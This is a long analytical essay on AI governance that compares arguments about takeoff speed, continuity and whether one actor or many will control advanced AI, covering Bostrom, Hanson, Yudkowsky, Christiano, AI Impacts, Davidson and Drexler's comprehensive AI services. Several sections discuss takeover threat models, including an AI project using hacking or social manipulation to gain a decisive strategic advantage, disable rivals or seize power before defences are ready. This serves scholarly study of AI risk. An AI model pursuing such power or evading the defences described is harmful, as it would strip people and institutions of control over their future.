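# Slow takeoff, comprehensive AI services and the multipolar assumption in AI governance

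## One winner or many: the question before 2018

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Its long-term branch deals with systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. A basic question in this branch is how many actors will control such systems. One government, company or machine might gain a large enough lead to determine the future alone, or several of similar strength might have to coexist.

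Around 2014, most writers on AI governance had a single winner in mind. By 2023, most were working on rules for several developers of similar strength. People often credit this change to a few texts, including Paul Christiano's 2018 case for a gradual takeoff, Eric Drexler's model of AI as a growing set of services, and Allan Dafoe's research agendas. They may be right, but writers may also have simply noticed that there were several comparable companies. Judging between these explanations requires knowing where the field started, which for many readers was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

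### The basic terms

Bostrom plots the ability of the most capable machine against time and marks three levels on the graph. The lowest is the ability of an ordinary adult with modern tools and information. The combined ability of all humanity is well above that, and what he calls strong superintelligence is far above both. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI climbs from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. During takeoff, the system may reach a *crossover*, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

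Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The word "slow" has since changed meaning. Christiano, an AI researcher, defines a *slow takeoff* as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could be over in a few years, and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

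Duration also differs from continuity. A *discontinuity* is an advance well above the past trend, and researchers measure its size by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A *continuous takeoff* has no large discontinuities, but it can still be quick in calendar time.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, deliberately made the idea broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enough people enforce on one another. In a *multipolar* world, several actors have comparable AI capability and none can dominate the rest.

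An actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it, and states could form a singleton by treaty without any of them ever having had such an advantage. In 2005 Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would probably form a singleton eventually, partly because of the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. He thought a singleton could stop arms races, but warned that if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it.

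### Bostrom's argument from lags

In Bostrom's initial analysis, whether one project wins depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far the second-best project trails the best. If the takeoff lasts days and the lag is several months, the leader finishes before the follower begins. If the takeoff lasts decades with the same lag, the two projects go through nearly all of it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could easily go either way.

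To estimate the lag he turned to races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
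| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom calls the gaps very approximate. For the fusion bomb, he also lists a 1953 Soviet test, but most of that bomb's power did not come from fusion. If the takeoff had lasted one week, none of the six followers would have started before the leader finished. Three would have started in time if it had lasted one year, and all six if it had lasted ten years.

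Six cases from one rivalry are weak evidence for a forecast about software. All six needed rockets or fissile material, and both governments kept secrets. Bostrom recognized this and suggested that mathematical inventions might be a closer match. His example is public-key cryptography. Academics published its two main ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The lag was again a few years, but it lasted only because the British work was secret.

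Two projects that are in takeoff at the same time may still differ greatly in capability. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to disable its rival. On the same timetable, any lead longer than three months leaves the follower short of the crossover when the leader finishes, and five of the six historical gaps are longer than three months.

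The example depends on progress speeding up near the end. Bostrom's reason for expecting this is a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. In a more extreme case, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's ability *I* and outsiders contribute a constant effort *c*, so growth follows d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. A system whose ability had been doubling every 18 months would then take 7.5 months for its first doubling after the crossover and improve a thousandfold within about 18 months.

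We can place two projects on this curve, though Bostrom does not. If one runs six months behind the other and nothing passes between them, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover. A year later it is about 2.3 times as capable, and five months after that about eight times. The ratio grows even though the lead stays at six months and the curve has no jump.

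The weak point is the assumption that nothing passes between the projects. Bostrom grants that followers copy, that employees leave with secrets, and that a government might nationalise a promising project or break it up, but he doubts that these forces grow with the gap. A follower that is too far behind may be unable to absorb what the leader is doing, and an AI system has no disgruntled staff for a rival to poach. These are reasons why a lead might last, but they do not show how often one would.

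The last step is from advantage to singleton. The United States may have had a decisive military advantage for some years after 1945, but it did not conquer the world. Bostrom lists what holds human organisations back: they gain less and less from extra resources, they are unsure what will follow, conspirators fear one another, and conquest kills people and costs money. He thinks most of these constraints would be weaker for a superintelligent machine, which he credits with "superpowers" such as hacking and social manipulation. Drexler later criticised this treatment.

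### Growth in one project or across the economy

The question of what passes between projects goes back to a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they shared in 2008. The debate later became a book of more than fifty essays. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account, presents it mainly as a disagreement about speed. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that more computing power and the AI's own contributions would bring a system to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years.

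The more important disagreement for governance was about where the growth would happen. Hanson accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the whole economy, but he rejected the idea of a *local* explosion, in which a project with a tiny share of the world's resources overtakes everyone else in weeks. After Bostrom's book came out, he argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks. Each task draws on many separate skills or pieces of software, so a system that innovates well in all areas needs thousands of good parts. The rest of the world is also improving such parts and selling them. A project that hides its improvements keeps rivals from using them, but it also gives up the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson therefore doubted that such a project could innovate faster than everyone else combined.

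Yudkowsky based his answer on general ability. He argued that a dull person and Einstein are close together on any broader scale of minds, though people see a wide gap between them. An AI could spend years below that narrow range and then cross it in a month or so. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Hanson saw the whole debate as one about "architectural" innovations, meaning single design changes with very large effects. One project can own such an innovation, if any exist, but it is hard to see how it could own enough of the improvements if progress comes from thousands of small ones. Hanson said he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference in his nine years as an AI researcher, but those years had ended two decades earlier.

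Well before 2018, in a reply that Katja Grace included in her notes, Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that defeating the world's armies would take much less than outproducing the world, and that an AI could steal. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, so a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft. He did allow for one exception. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

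Katja Grace added that all the copies of an AI program together could be far more capable than humanity without any one party having a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. Much depends on whether the developer sells its system or keeps it for its own use. She doubted that a lone inventor of writing would have done well to keep it secret and try to seize power.

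### Four variables

These arguments involve four variables, which later writers often merged. *Speed* is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. *Continuity* is whether progress follows its earlier trend or jumps above it. *Locality* is how much of the improvement made inside one project stays there. The *number of comparable actors* is how many end up close enough in capability that none can dominate the others.

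*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* clearly merges the speed of takeoff with the number of winners. It predicts that a gradual takeoff would bring the usual competition among many actors, while a sudden one would leave a single actor in complete control. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* reports a similar argument, which its author had often heard from people who had come to reject the older picture. They reasoned that because technological jumps are rare, there would be no single winner. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on an online wiki, separates the two questions. It describes steady progress up to some threshold just below human level, followed by a very quick local takeoff. Policymakers would have had their warning, but the first project across the threshold would still have a massive lead.

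All four combinations of speed and continuity can end either way:

| Speed | Jumps? | How one actor could win | How several could stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Yes | The project that makes the jump keeps it secret | The key idea leaks within days and rivals have the hardware to use it |
| Months | No | A six-month lead widens as progress speeds up | Rivals trail by a few weeks and buy the same tools |
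| Decades | Yes | A late jump comes too quickly for rivals to copy | Rivals copy each jump within a few years |
| Decades | No | One actor keeps growing faster and absorbs its rivals | Firms sell their improvements and growth spreads, as Hanson expected |

Bostrom's comparison of lags still implies that a short takeoff makes a single winner more likely, but only if the leader's gains stay with the leader. Proving that progress will be smooth would not establish whether they do.

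### Many actors in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom gave the multipolar case its own chapter, and the chapter is bleak. Once people can copy digital workers cheaply, wages fall, possibly below what a human needs to live. He compares human workers to horses in the United States, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Humans who own capital could grow very rich, but competition among digital minds might favour ones that do nothing except work, and perhaps ones that have no consciousness.

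Even if the first transition left several powers, that might not last. A second breakthrough might come when machines were doing research thousands of times faster than people. A lead of a few days, too small to matter in the first transition, could then be decisive.

In a later chapter, Bostrom discusses *race dynamics*, the pressure on rivals to give up safety for speed when being ahead brings large rewards. In the model he describes, each team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions, and the best performer builds the first superintelligence. If all teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so in equilibrium every team takes none. Five teams produce more risk than two, and risk rises further when teams can see one another's capabilities. Bostrom's remedies include joint projects and a "windfall clause", under which a company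 would promise to share profits above a very high threshold with all of humanity.

The book therefore already contained much of what governance researchers took up later, and only the emphasis changed. Bostrom agreed that a slower takeoff would make a multipolar outcome more likely, but he thought it "very doubtful" that such an outcome was desirable, and he counted the better chance of a singleton among the advantages of a fast takeoff. Katja Grace remarked in 2014 that few people believed a single AI project would get to dictate the future, often because they disagreed with Bostrom's earlier chapter on how fast takeoff would be.

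## The 2018 essays for continuous takeoff

Two essays published in February 2018 set out the case against a sudden takeoff. On 23 February, the research group AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which reviewed the reasons for expecting a jump. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The next day, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued directly for gradual change. Both essays are mainly about continuity, though people have often used them to predict how many actors will have powerful AI.

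### Christiano's argument

Christiano begins with two pictures of how AGI might arrive. It could be a breakthrough inside a small group, or it could be an acceleration spread across the wider economy or a large firm. He expected the acceleration, and his case rests on two premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first.
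2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power.

If both are true, the world will already have changed radically by the time the most powerful systems exist.

Christiano's test for this is the four-year doubling of world output that defines a slow takeoff. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows at 3% or 4%. In the fast takeoff he argues against, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected AI that could produce 50% growth to come years before AI that could produce 100%.

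A takeoff can pass this test and still be very quick. Christiano had in mind growth in which each doubling is shorter than the last. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and a one-year doubling, and growth hits some physical limit within another year. Christiano wrote that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI starts to have large effects sooner.

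Most of the essay answers arguments for a sudden jump in AI capability. Christiano thought the best of them was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains even though only humans build nuclear reactors. If an AI just short of AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and one more small improvement would make it vastly more capable. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for individual reproductive success, not usefulness, and that the ability to do science was a side effect. AI developers try to make every system useful, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. He thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

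Christiano responded similarly to the argument from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving AI. He argued that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it, so the feedback will start weakly and build up. Another argument for a fast takeoff is that AGI depends on one missing insight. Christiano did not think many technologies had developed like that, and AI applications so far had depended little on single insights. He asked believers in a fast takeoff for their best historical examples.

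These replies rely on the same economic reasoning. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker AI that would still transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The argument holds only if investors can see the opportunity. Christiano was also less sure of his conclusion than some who cite him. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

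### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts used the history of technology to study the question, measuring each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

By 2018, AI Impacts had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years of progress on measures that people naturally care about, and knew of several other likely ones. It excluded measures that had only just started from zero, because any new product is infinitely far ahead of a trend of zero. Since the base rate is so low, there must be some special reason to expect a jump near AGI. AI Impacts examined eleven proposed reasons and found none convincing, though it called the matter an open question.

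Some of AI Impacts' answers go beyond Christiano's. One proposed reason to expect a jump is that a developer with one AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts pointed out that all software can be copied, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one already on the same machines, so copying can magnify a jump but does not create one.

Another reason is that steady technical progress may cross a threshold of usefulness. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it, so bullet speed might jump but value for money would not. Nuclear weapons fit this to some extent, since they were a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram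 but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. However, value for money is the wrong measure for a question about domination. In 1945, the fact that only one country had the bomb mattered more than the cost per unit of explosive power.

AI Impacts also tested the base rate. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances and found historical data on 38 related trends. They fitted a linear or exponential curve to the progress before each new data point and measured how far ahead of that curve the point was. They then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be convincing.

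| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, with a clear break from the trend | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, with a clear break from the trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, clear jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a high-temperature superconductor and nuclear weapons. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so 12 out of 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a normal rate. Even so, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously", though still not very common. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years.

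The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is an awkward case for the 2018 essays. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but they could not improve the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Gradual progress in speed and range had produced a jump in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean, equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace thought intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. She also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be a sign that more fast progress will follow.

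Counting in years also makes jumps harder to detect in a fast-moving field. If performance doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a thousandfold advance, and a hundred-year one requires a factor of about 10³⁰. The six-month lead in Bostrom's example would not appear in the study. The study is good evidence of how rare jumps are, but it provides almost no evidence of how often one project gets far enough ahead to dominate the others.

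### Where the many actors come from

AI Impacts does connect continuity to the number of winners. It lists three things that a discontinuity makes more likely, beginning with "A party gaining decisive strategic advantage" and "A single important 'deployment' event". It adds, "Arguably, the first two require some large discontinuity," and concludes that the importance of planning for them depends on how likely a discontinuity is. It thus tentatively suggests that no party would gain a decisive advantage without a large discontinuity, but it gives no argument for this.

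Christiano does not argue that a slow takeoff would be multipolar. He describes the fast takeoff he rejects this way: "Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage." It does not follow that nobody has one in a slow takeoff, though a reader could easily infer it. He comes closest to arguing this when he extends his point about investors. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, he writes, others could have spent less at an earlier date to get a large military advantage and then "take your stuff". This is a reason to doubt that the last project to arrive will win, but not a reason to expect many survivors, since a project that takes its rivals' assets is well on the way to dominating them. He also gives a single large firm as one of two places where a slow takeoff could happen.

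According to Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who wrote the soft-takeoff post for AI Impacts, people often cite Christiano when they argue that no single project will win because sudden jumps in progress are rare. In Kokotajlo's paraphrase, they add to Christiano's argument that there will "always be other projects" that are only slightly less powerful, and that coalitions will form against the front-runner. Kokotajlo rejected their conclusion.

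The argument needs two assumptions that Christiano's premises do not provide. Gains must spread quickly enough, through trade or theft, to keep the rivals close, and the rivals must be willing and able to act together. Both assumptions could be true, but neither follows from weaker AI coming before stronger AI, because the same company could build both systems.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued about it in a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

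Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful technology has weaker predecessors, but he denied that they have nearly as much effect. A system with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the impact. For example, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with an average of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with an average of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. If self-improvement works like this, the AI that exists a month before takeoff may be mediocre and have had very little effect on the world.

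Christiano answered by comparing how fast AI improves AI with how fast people already do. If people contribute *x* and AI contributes *y*, total progress is *x* + *y*, and AI overtakes people when *y* is about as large as *x*. He guessed that AI would then need about a year to double its impact. He also described AI making all of AI research twice as fast, then doubling the speed again six months later, and again three months after that. He could not see why AI would overtake people only once it was doubling its ability every ten seconds.

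This is a good reply to the chain reaction argument, because human researchers keep progress going even while the AI's own contribution is small. But it assumes people will use AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, people refused or were unable to use it this way and then one day started.

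They also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a creature that could go to the Moon. He concluded that some small changes to a mind's design must have very wide effects, and that AI researchers might find one. He thought Christiano had shown that AI could develop differently, but not that it would. I think Yudkowsky is right about what is possible, but we can learn little from one case of blind selection about how often well-funded researchers would come across such a change unprepared.

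Yudkowsky's point about what he called secrets is the part of the exchange most relevant to the number of actors. He said Christiano's argument holds only if nobody overlooks a profitable path to AGI. Otherwise, one group could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Other companies were spending billions on software at the time, but no comparable team was building anything like it.

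Christiano replied that this happens when a field moves from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of the trend. He expected trillions of dollars of investment by the time of AGI. Once companies are spending hundreds of billions, he said, "it is hard to pull ahead (though could still happen)". This supports the expectation of several comparable actors, but it depends on heavy competition between investors, which smooth progress alone would not produce.

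Yudkowsky pointed out that the chip manufacturer TSMC was well ahead of its competitors in an industry known for steady improvement and huge investment. Christiano expected Nvidia, which designs the chips most used for AI, to lose its lead gradually and its shares to fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Less than three years later, Nvidia was for a time the most valuable company in the world. Its lead survived the kind of investment boom that Christiano thought would erode leads, though one chip designer is not much evidence about AI developers.

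### Output as a measure

Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by world output. He expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and bureaucracy hold back most of the economy. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it. Christiano answered that factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors had plenty of room to grow, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. He thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

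By the end of their discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano had found their disagreement hard to test. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable model, even if someone could do so with a model that ended the world. Years of ordinary growth would therefore fit his view, and would also fit Christiano's if powerful AI were still far off.

Another problem is technical: a thousandfold difference in what AI can do can have almost no effect on the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half the goods in the basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The basket then costs 55% of what it did. If AI makes the same goods 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs just over 50%, because the goods that AI has not improved make up nearly all of the cost.

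For governance, the bigger problem is that growth figures could show a takeoff only after someone had gained decisive power. An AI that could break into rivals' computers or design new weapons might give its owner that power before adding much to output. Growth figures do still measure whether AI has visibly changed the world before the most dangerous systems arrive, which Christiano cared about.

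### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson measured takeoff by what AI can do instead of by output. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He first estimates how much more "effective compute" the later system needs. This measure combines the amount of computing used in training with the quality of the algorithms. He then models how quickly effective compute will grow, accounting for research done by AI systems that are not yet AGI.

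None of this requires a jump. If the later system needed 10,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years, or less if AI sped up the research along the way. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 50% chance of a takeoff shorter than three years and about a 25% chance of one shorter than a year. These odds assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100, and he warned that they were not robust.

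Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. It also reported that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation. Such a takeoff could easily fail Christiano's test, because three years is too short for a complete four-year doubling unless growth had already sped up before AI could do 20% of the tasks. Three years is also short enough for a lead of several months to matter.

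### Capability and output in 2026

By late 2026, researchers could compare AI's abilities with its economic effects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

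In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Both figures measure the effects of investment and share prices, not of work that AI has done. Furman thought the signs of productivity gains from AI were small and open to dispute.

So far, this is evidence against the claim that weaker AI transforms the economy first. A system that can do two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects to a professional standard is a much weaker version of AGI, yet growth is nowhere near 19% a year. However, Furman's figures cover only the United States, and they date from 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so they cannot reflect its use. The models businesses had used for most of the previous year were much weaker. Freelance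 projects are also only one kind of work, and an agent that fails on most of them still needs someone to check its work.

Christiano was right about investment. In 2021 he predicted that spending on AI would rise rapidly, largely in the hope of future profits, and Furman expects the data-centre boom to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. Output has so far been closer to what Yudkowsky expected, though not clearly for the reason he gave. Few regulations stop a company from giving a freelance project to an AI, so slow adoption probably explains more of the gap than legal barriers do.

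The delay also complicates the four-year test. Even if world growth rose to 19% immediately, output would not finish doubling until late 2030. If AI becomes far more capable than people before then, output might suddenly grow much faster, and the takeoff would fail Christiano's test even if AI had improved without any jumps. Or output might respond slowly to superhuman AI too, and the takeoff would pass the test even though the economy had changed little before such systems existed.

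In either case, very powerful AI would arrive in an economy much like the present one, which Christiano's essay argued was unlikely. He expected weaker AI to have already made the world rich and unfamiliar by then, so a leader in AI would face rivals with strong AI-driven economies and armies. If AI capability keeps outpacing economic output, those rivals may have access to good models but not have had time to build much with them.

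## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Christiano and AI Impacts asked how smoothly AI would improve, while Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, asked what form the improving AI would take. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and circulated his answer as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018. The institute published them in January 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of about 200 pages. Drexler (2019) expected that a growing range of AI services, each suited to certain tasks, would together come to cover everything people can do. He called this model *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS, and argued that superintelligence need not arrive as one machine with goals of its own.

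Drexler thought one organisation could end up with most of the capability, even in a world of many separate AI services, and he explains how in a short section near the end of the report. This is easy to miss because a world of separate services sounds like one with many powerful actors.

### Automating AI research one task at a time

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler's slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, gives the argument in a few lines. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. AI can take over human tasks, so it can take over these, and better AI then helps people build better AI. The report lays out the reasoning in three steps:

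1. Suppose that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up every human task.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate and speed up every part of AI research.

The conclusion follows, but the first step assumes most of it. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do every human task has no reason to accept the third step. Drexler also gave no dates. By 2017, programs could search for better neural network designs and training algorithms, but people had to define what the programs searched through. He expected AI research to depend on this kind of human insight for some time.

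The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 90% of research work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, research as a whole goes about nine times faster. If people do only 1%, it goes about 50 times faster, and if they do none, 100 times. Progress could therefore speed up sharply when AI takes over the last few tasks, even if it takes over tasks one by one. Drexler thought people could keep control without slowing basic research, because they could set its direction and monitor it from outside the main loop.

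In this process, tools improve other tools, so the technology as a whole improves without any machine rewriting itself. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey, who says Drexler removed the "self" from self-improvement, much as he had earlier replaced self-replicating nanomachines with small factories.

The CAIS argument holds at any pace and in any order of automation, so it is not a model of slow takeoff. Drexler called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he warned that crime, military instability and economic disruption might arrive sooner than people expected.

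### Services and general ability

A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. His main example is translation. A translation system takes in text and produces text, and then the task is over. Knowing a great deal about psychology, history or chemical engineering would make it better at translating, perhaps far better than any human. However, if its developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler saw no reason for it to make plans about the future of the world, since they would waste computation without improving the translation.

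Drexler distinguished between developing a system and using it. AI developers usually separate the two, whereas people learn on the job, so we tend to think of learning and doing as parts of one mind. A company can train its driving software on millions of miles of data a day from a whole fleet, test the result, and then send every car the same fixed version. The software in the car does not need to be able to design new software. Drexler thought this separation made systems easier to test, because the product does not change after the tests.

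General ability comes from the whole set of services, or, as Drexler's slides put it, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". The set is comprehensive because it includes services that develop new services. Suppose a city wants an AI to find cracks in bridges from photographs, and no such service exists. One service interprets the request and asks what counts as a dangerous crack. Others propose a design, train it, test it and monitor it in use. The set can now inspect bridges, which nothing in it could do before, though no single service can do everything.

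Drexler accepted that people could build general agents with long-term goals, but he thought they would have little reason to, because services could do the same work with less risk. The model is therefore partly a forecast and partly advice. He also listed dangers of AI services, including criminals with powerful services, highly addictive products, and groups of services that begin to behave like an agent.

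### How many actors the model implies

Four short sections of the report (31 to 34) bear on how many actors would hold advanced AI, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

In section 31, Drexler returns to Bostrom's "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom defined a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes this from a *supercapability*, an ability that is enormous by present standards. If ten countries all have software that can break into any computer from 2019, they all have a supercapability in hacking, but none has a superpower because the others have equally good defences.

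Drexler is right that a machine does not dominate the world just by being superintelligent, a point often missed. But in the same section he writes that using AI for AI research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders, and that such a gap in economic production, strategy or hacking could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Whether it does depends on the situation and partly on people's choices.

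In Section 32, Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could coexist with hostile superintelligent agents. People would first use AI services to design attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulation. The simulations would give attackers the benefit of the doubt about what is possible, and give defenders far greater resources. People would then deploy the best defences, monitor the physical resources of anyone they did not trust, and intervene when a threat appeared. As an example of a defence against superintelligent hacking, Drexler cites operating systems that already come with mathematical proofs of security.

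All of this takes time, and the defenders need to finish it before a dangerous agent exists. An early reader asked why nobody would use the new services to build such an agent at once. Drexler's general answer, that agents add little value, is weak here because the chance to seize power before the defences are ready could be very valuable to somebody.

A prepared world need not have many powers either. Preparation goes unopposed only if the strongest actors cooperate or one of them is far enough ahead to ignore the others. A security system that could overrule any hostile actor might also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, particularly if one body ran it. Drexler hoped for impartial defence but did not specify what political order would provide it. He doubted that anyone could take over the world through a single benevolent AI, partly because powerful actors would act first to stop it, but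 this reason assumes that several powerful actors still exist.

Section 33 of Drexler's report gives its best evidence that AI capability would be widely spread. Drexler finds it hard to imagine most of the world's AI capability inside one confined system, or "box". Research in 2019 involved many groups, tools and applications, and anyone who can run one copy of a program can usually run many. He therefore expects any single AI to exist alongside others of similar capability, which people could use to check it.

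However, Drexler compares one system with everything around it, and a single company could own much of that. Copies of a model are peers of one another even if they all run in the same data centre. Drexler also observes that competitive AI research needs very large computing resources, which favours rich organisations over small ones.

Drexler addresses organisations directly in section 34. AI research was decentralised when he wrote, and he thought automated research could stay that way. But he expected automation to strengthen the advantages of proprietary tools, integrated systems and corporate resources. If proprietary tools sharply accelerated progress, wide gaps could open between competitors, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader". The research could still consist of the same separate tasks, since how a company divides up its software has little to do with how many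 companies there are.

Drexler did not take sides on whether it would be better to concentrate AI abilities or divide them between organisations. Concentration might make AI easier to control. Splitting complementary abilities between organisations might make those organisations depend on one another and let each see the others' work.

### Many systems with one owner

Suppose one company runs a thousand AI services, 900 for customers and 100 for its own AI research. Each has a fixed budget and a limited task, and human managers make the strategic decisions. Everything about these services fits Drexler's description.

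Suppose the research services let the company work at twice its old speed in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third. In three years it makes what would have been 14 years of progress at its old speed. A rival of the same size can rent the 900 customer services but not the 100 research services, so it makes only three years of progress. If the company had sold the rival its research services as soon as they worked, both would have made 14. The two cases differ only in the company's sales policy.

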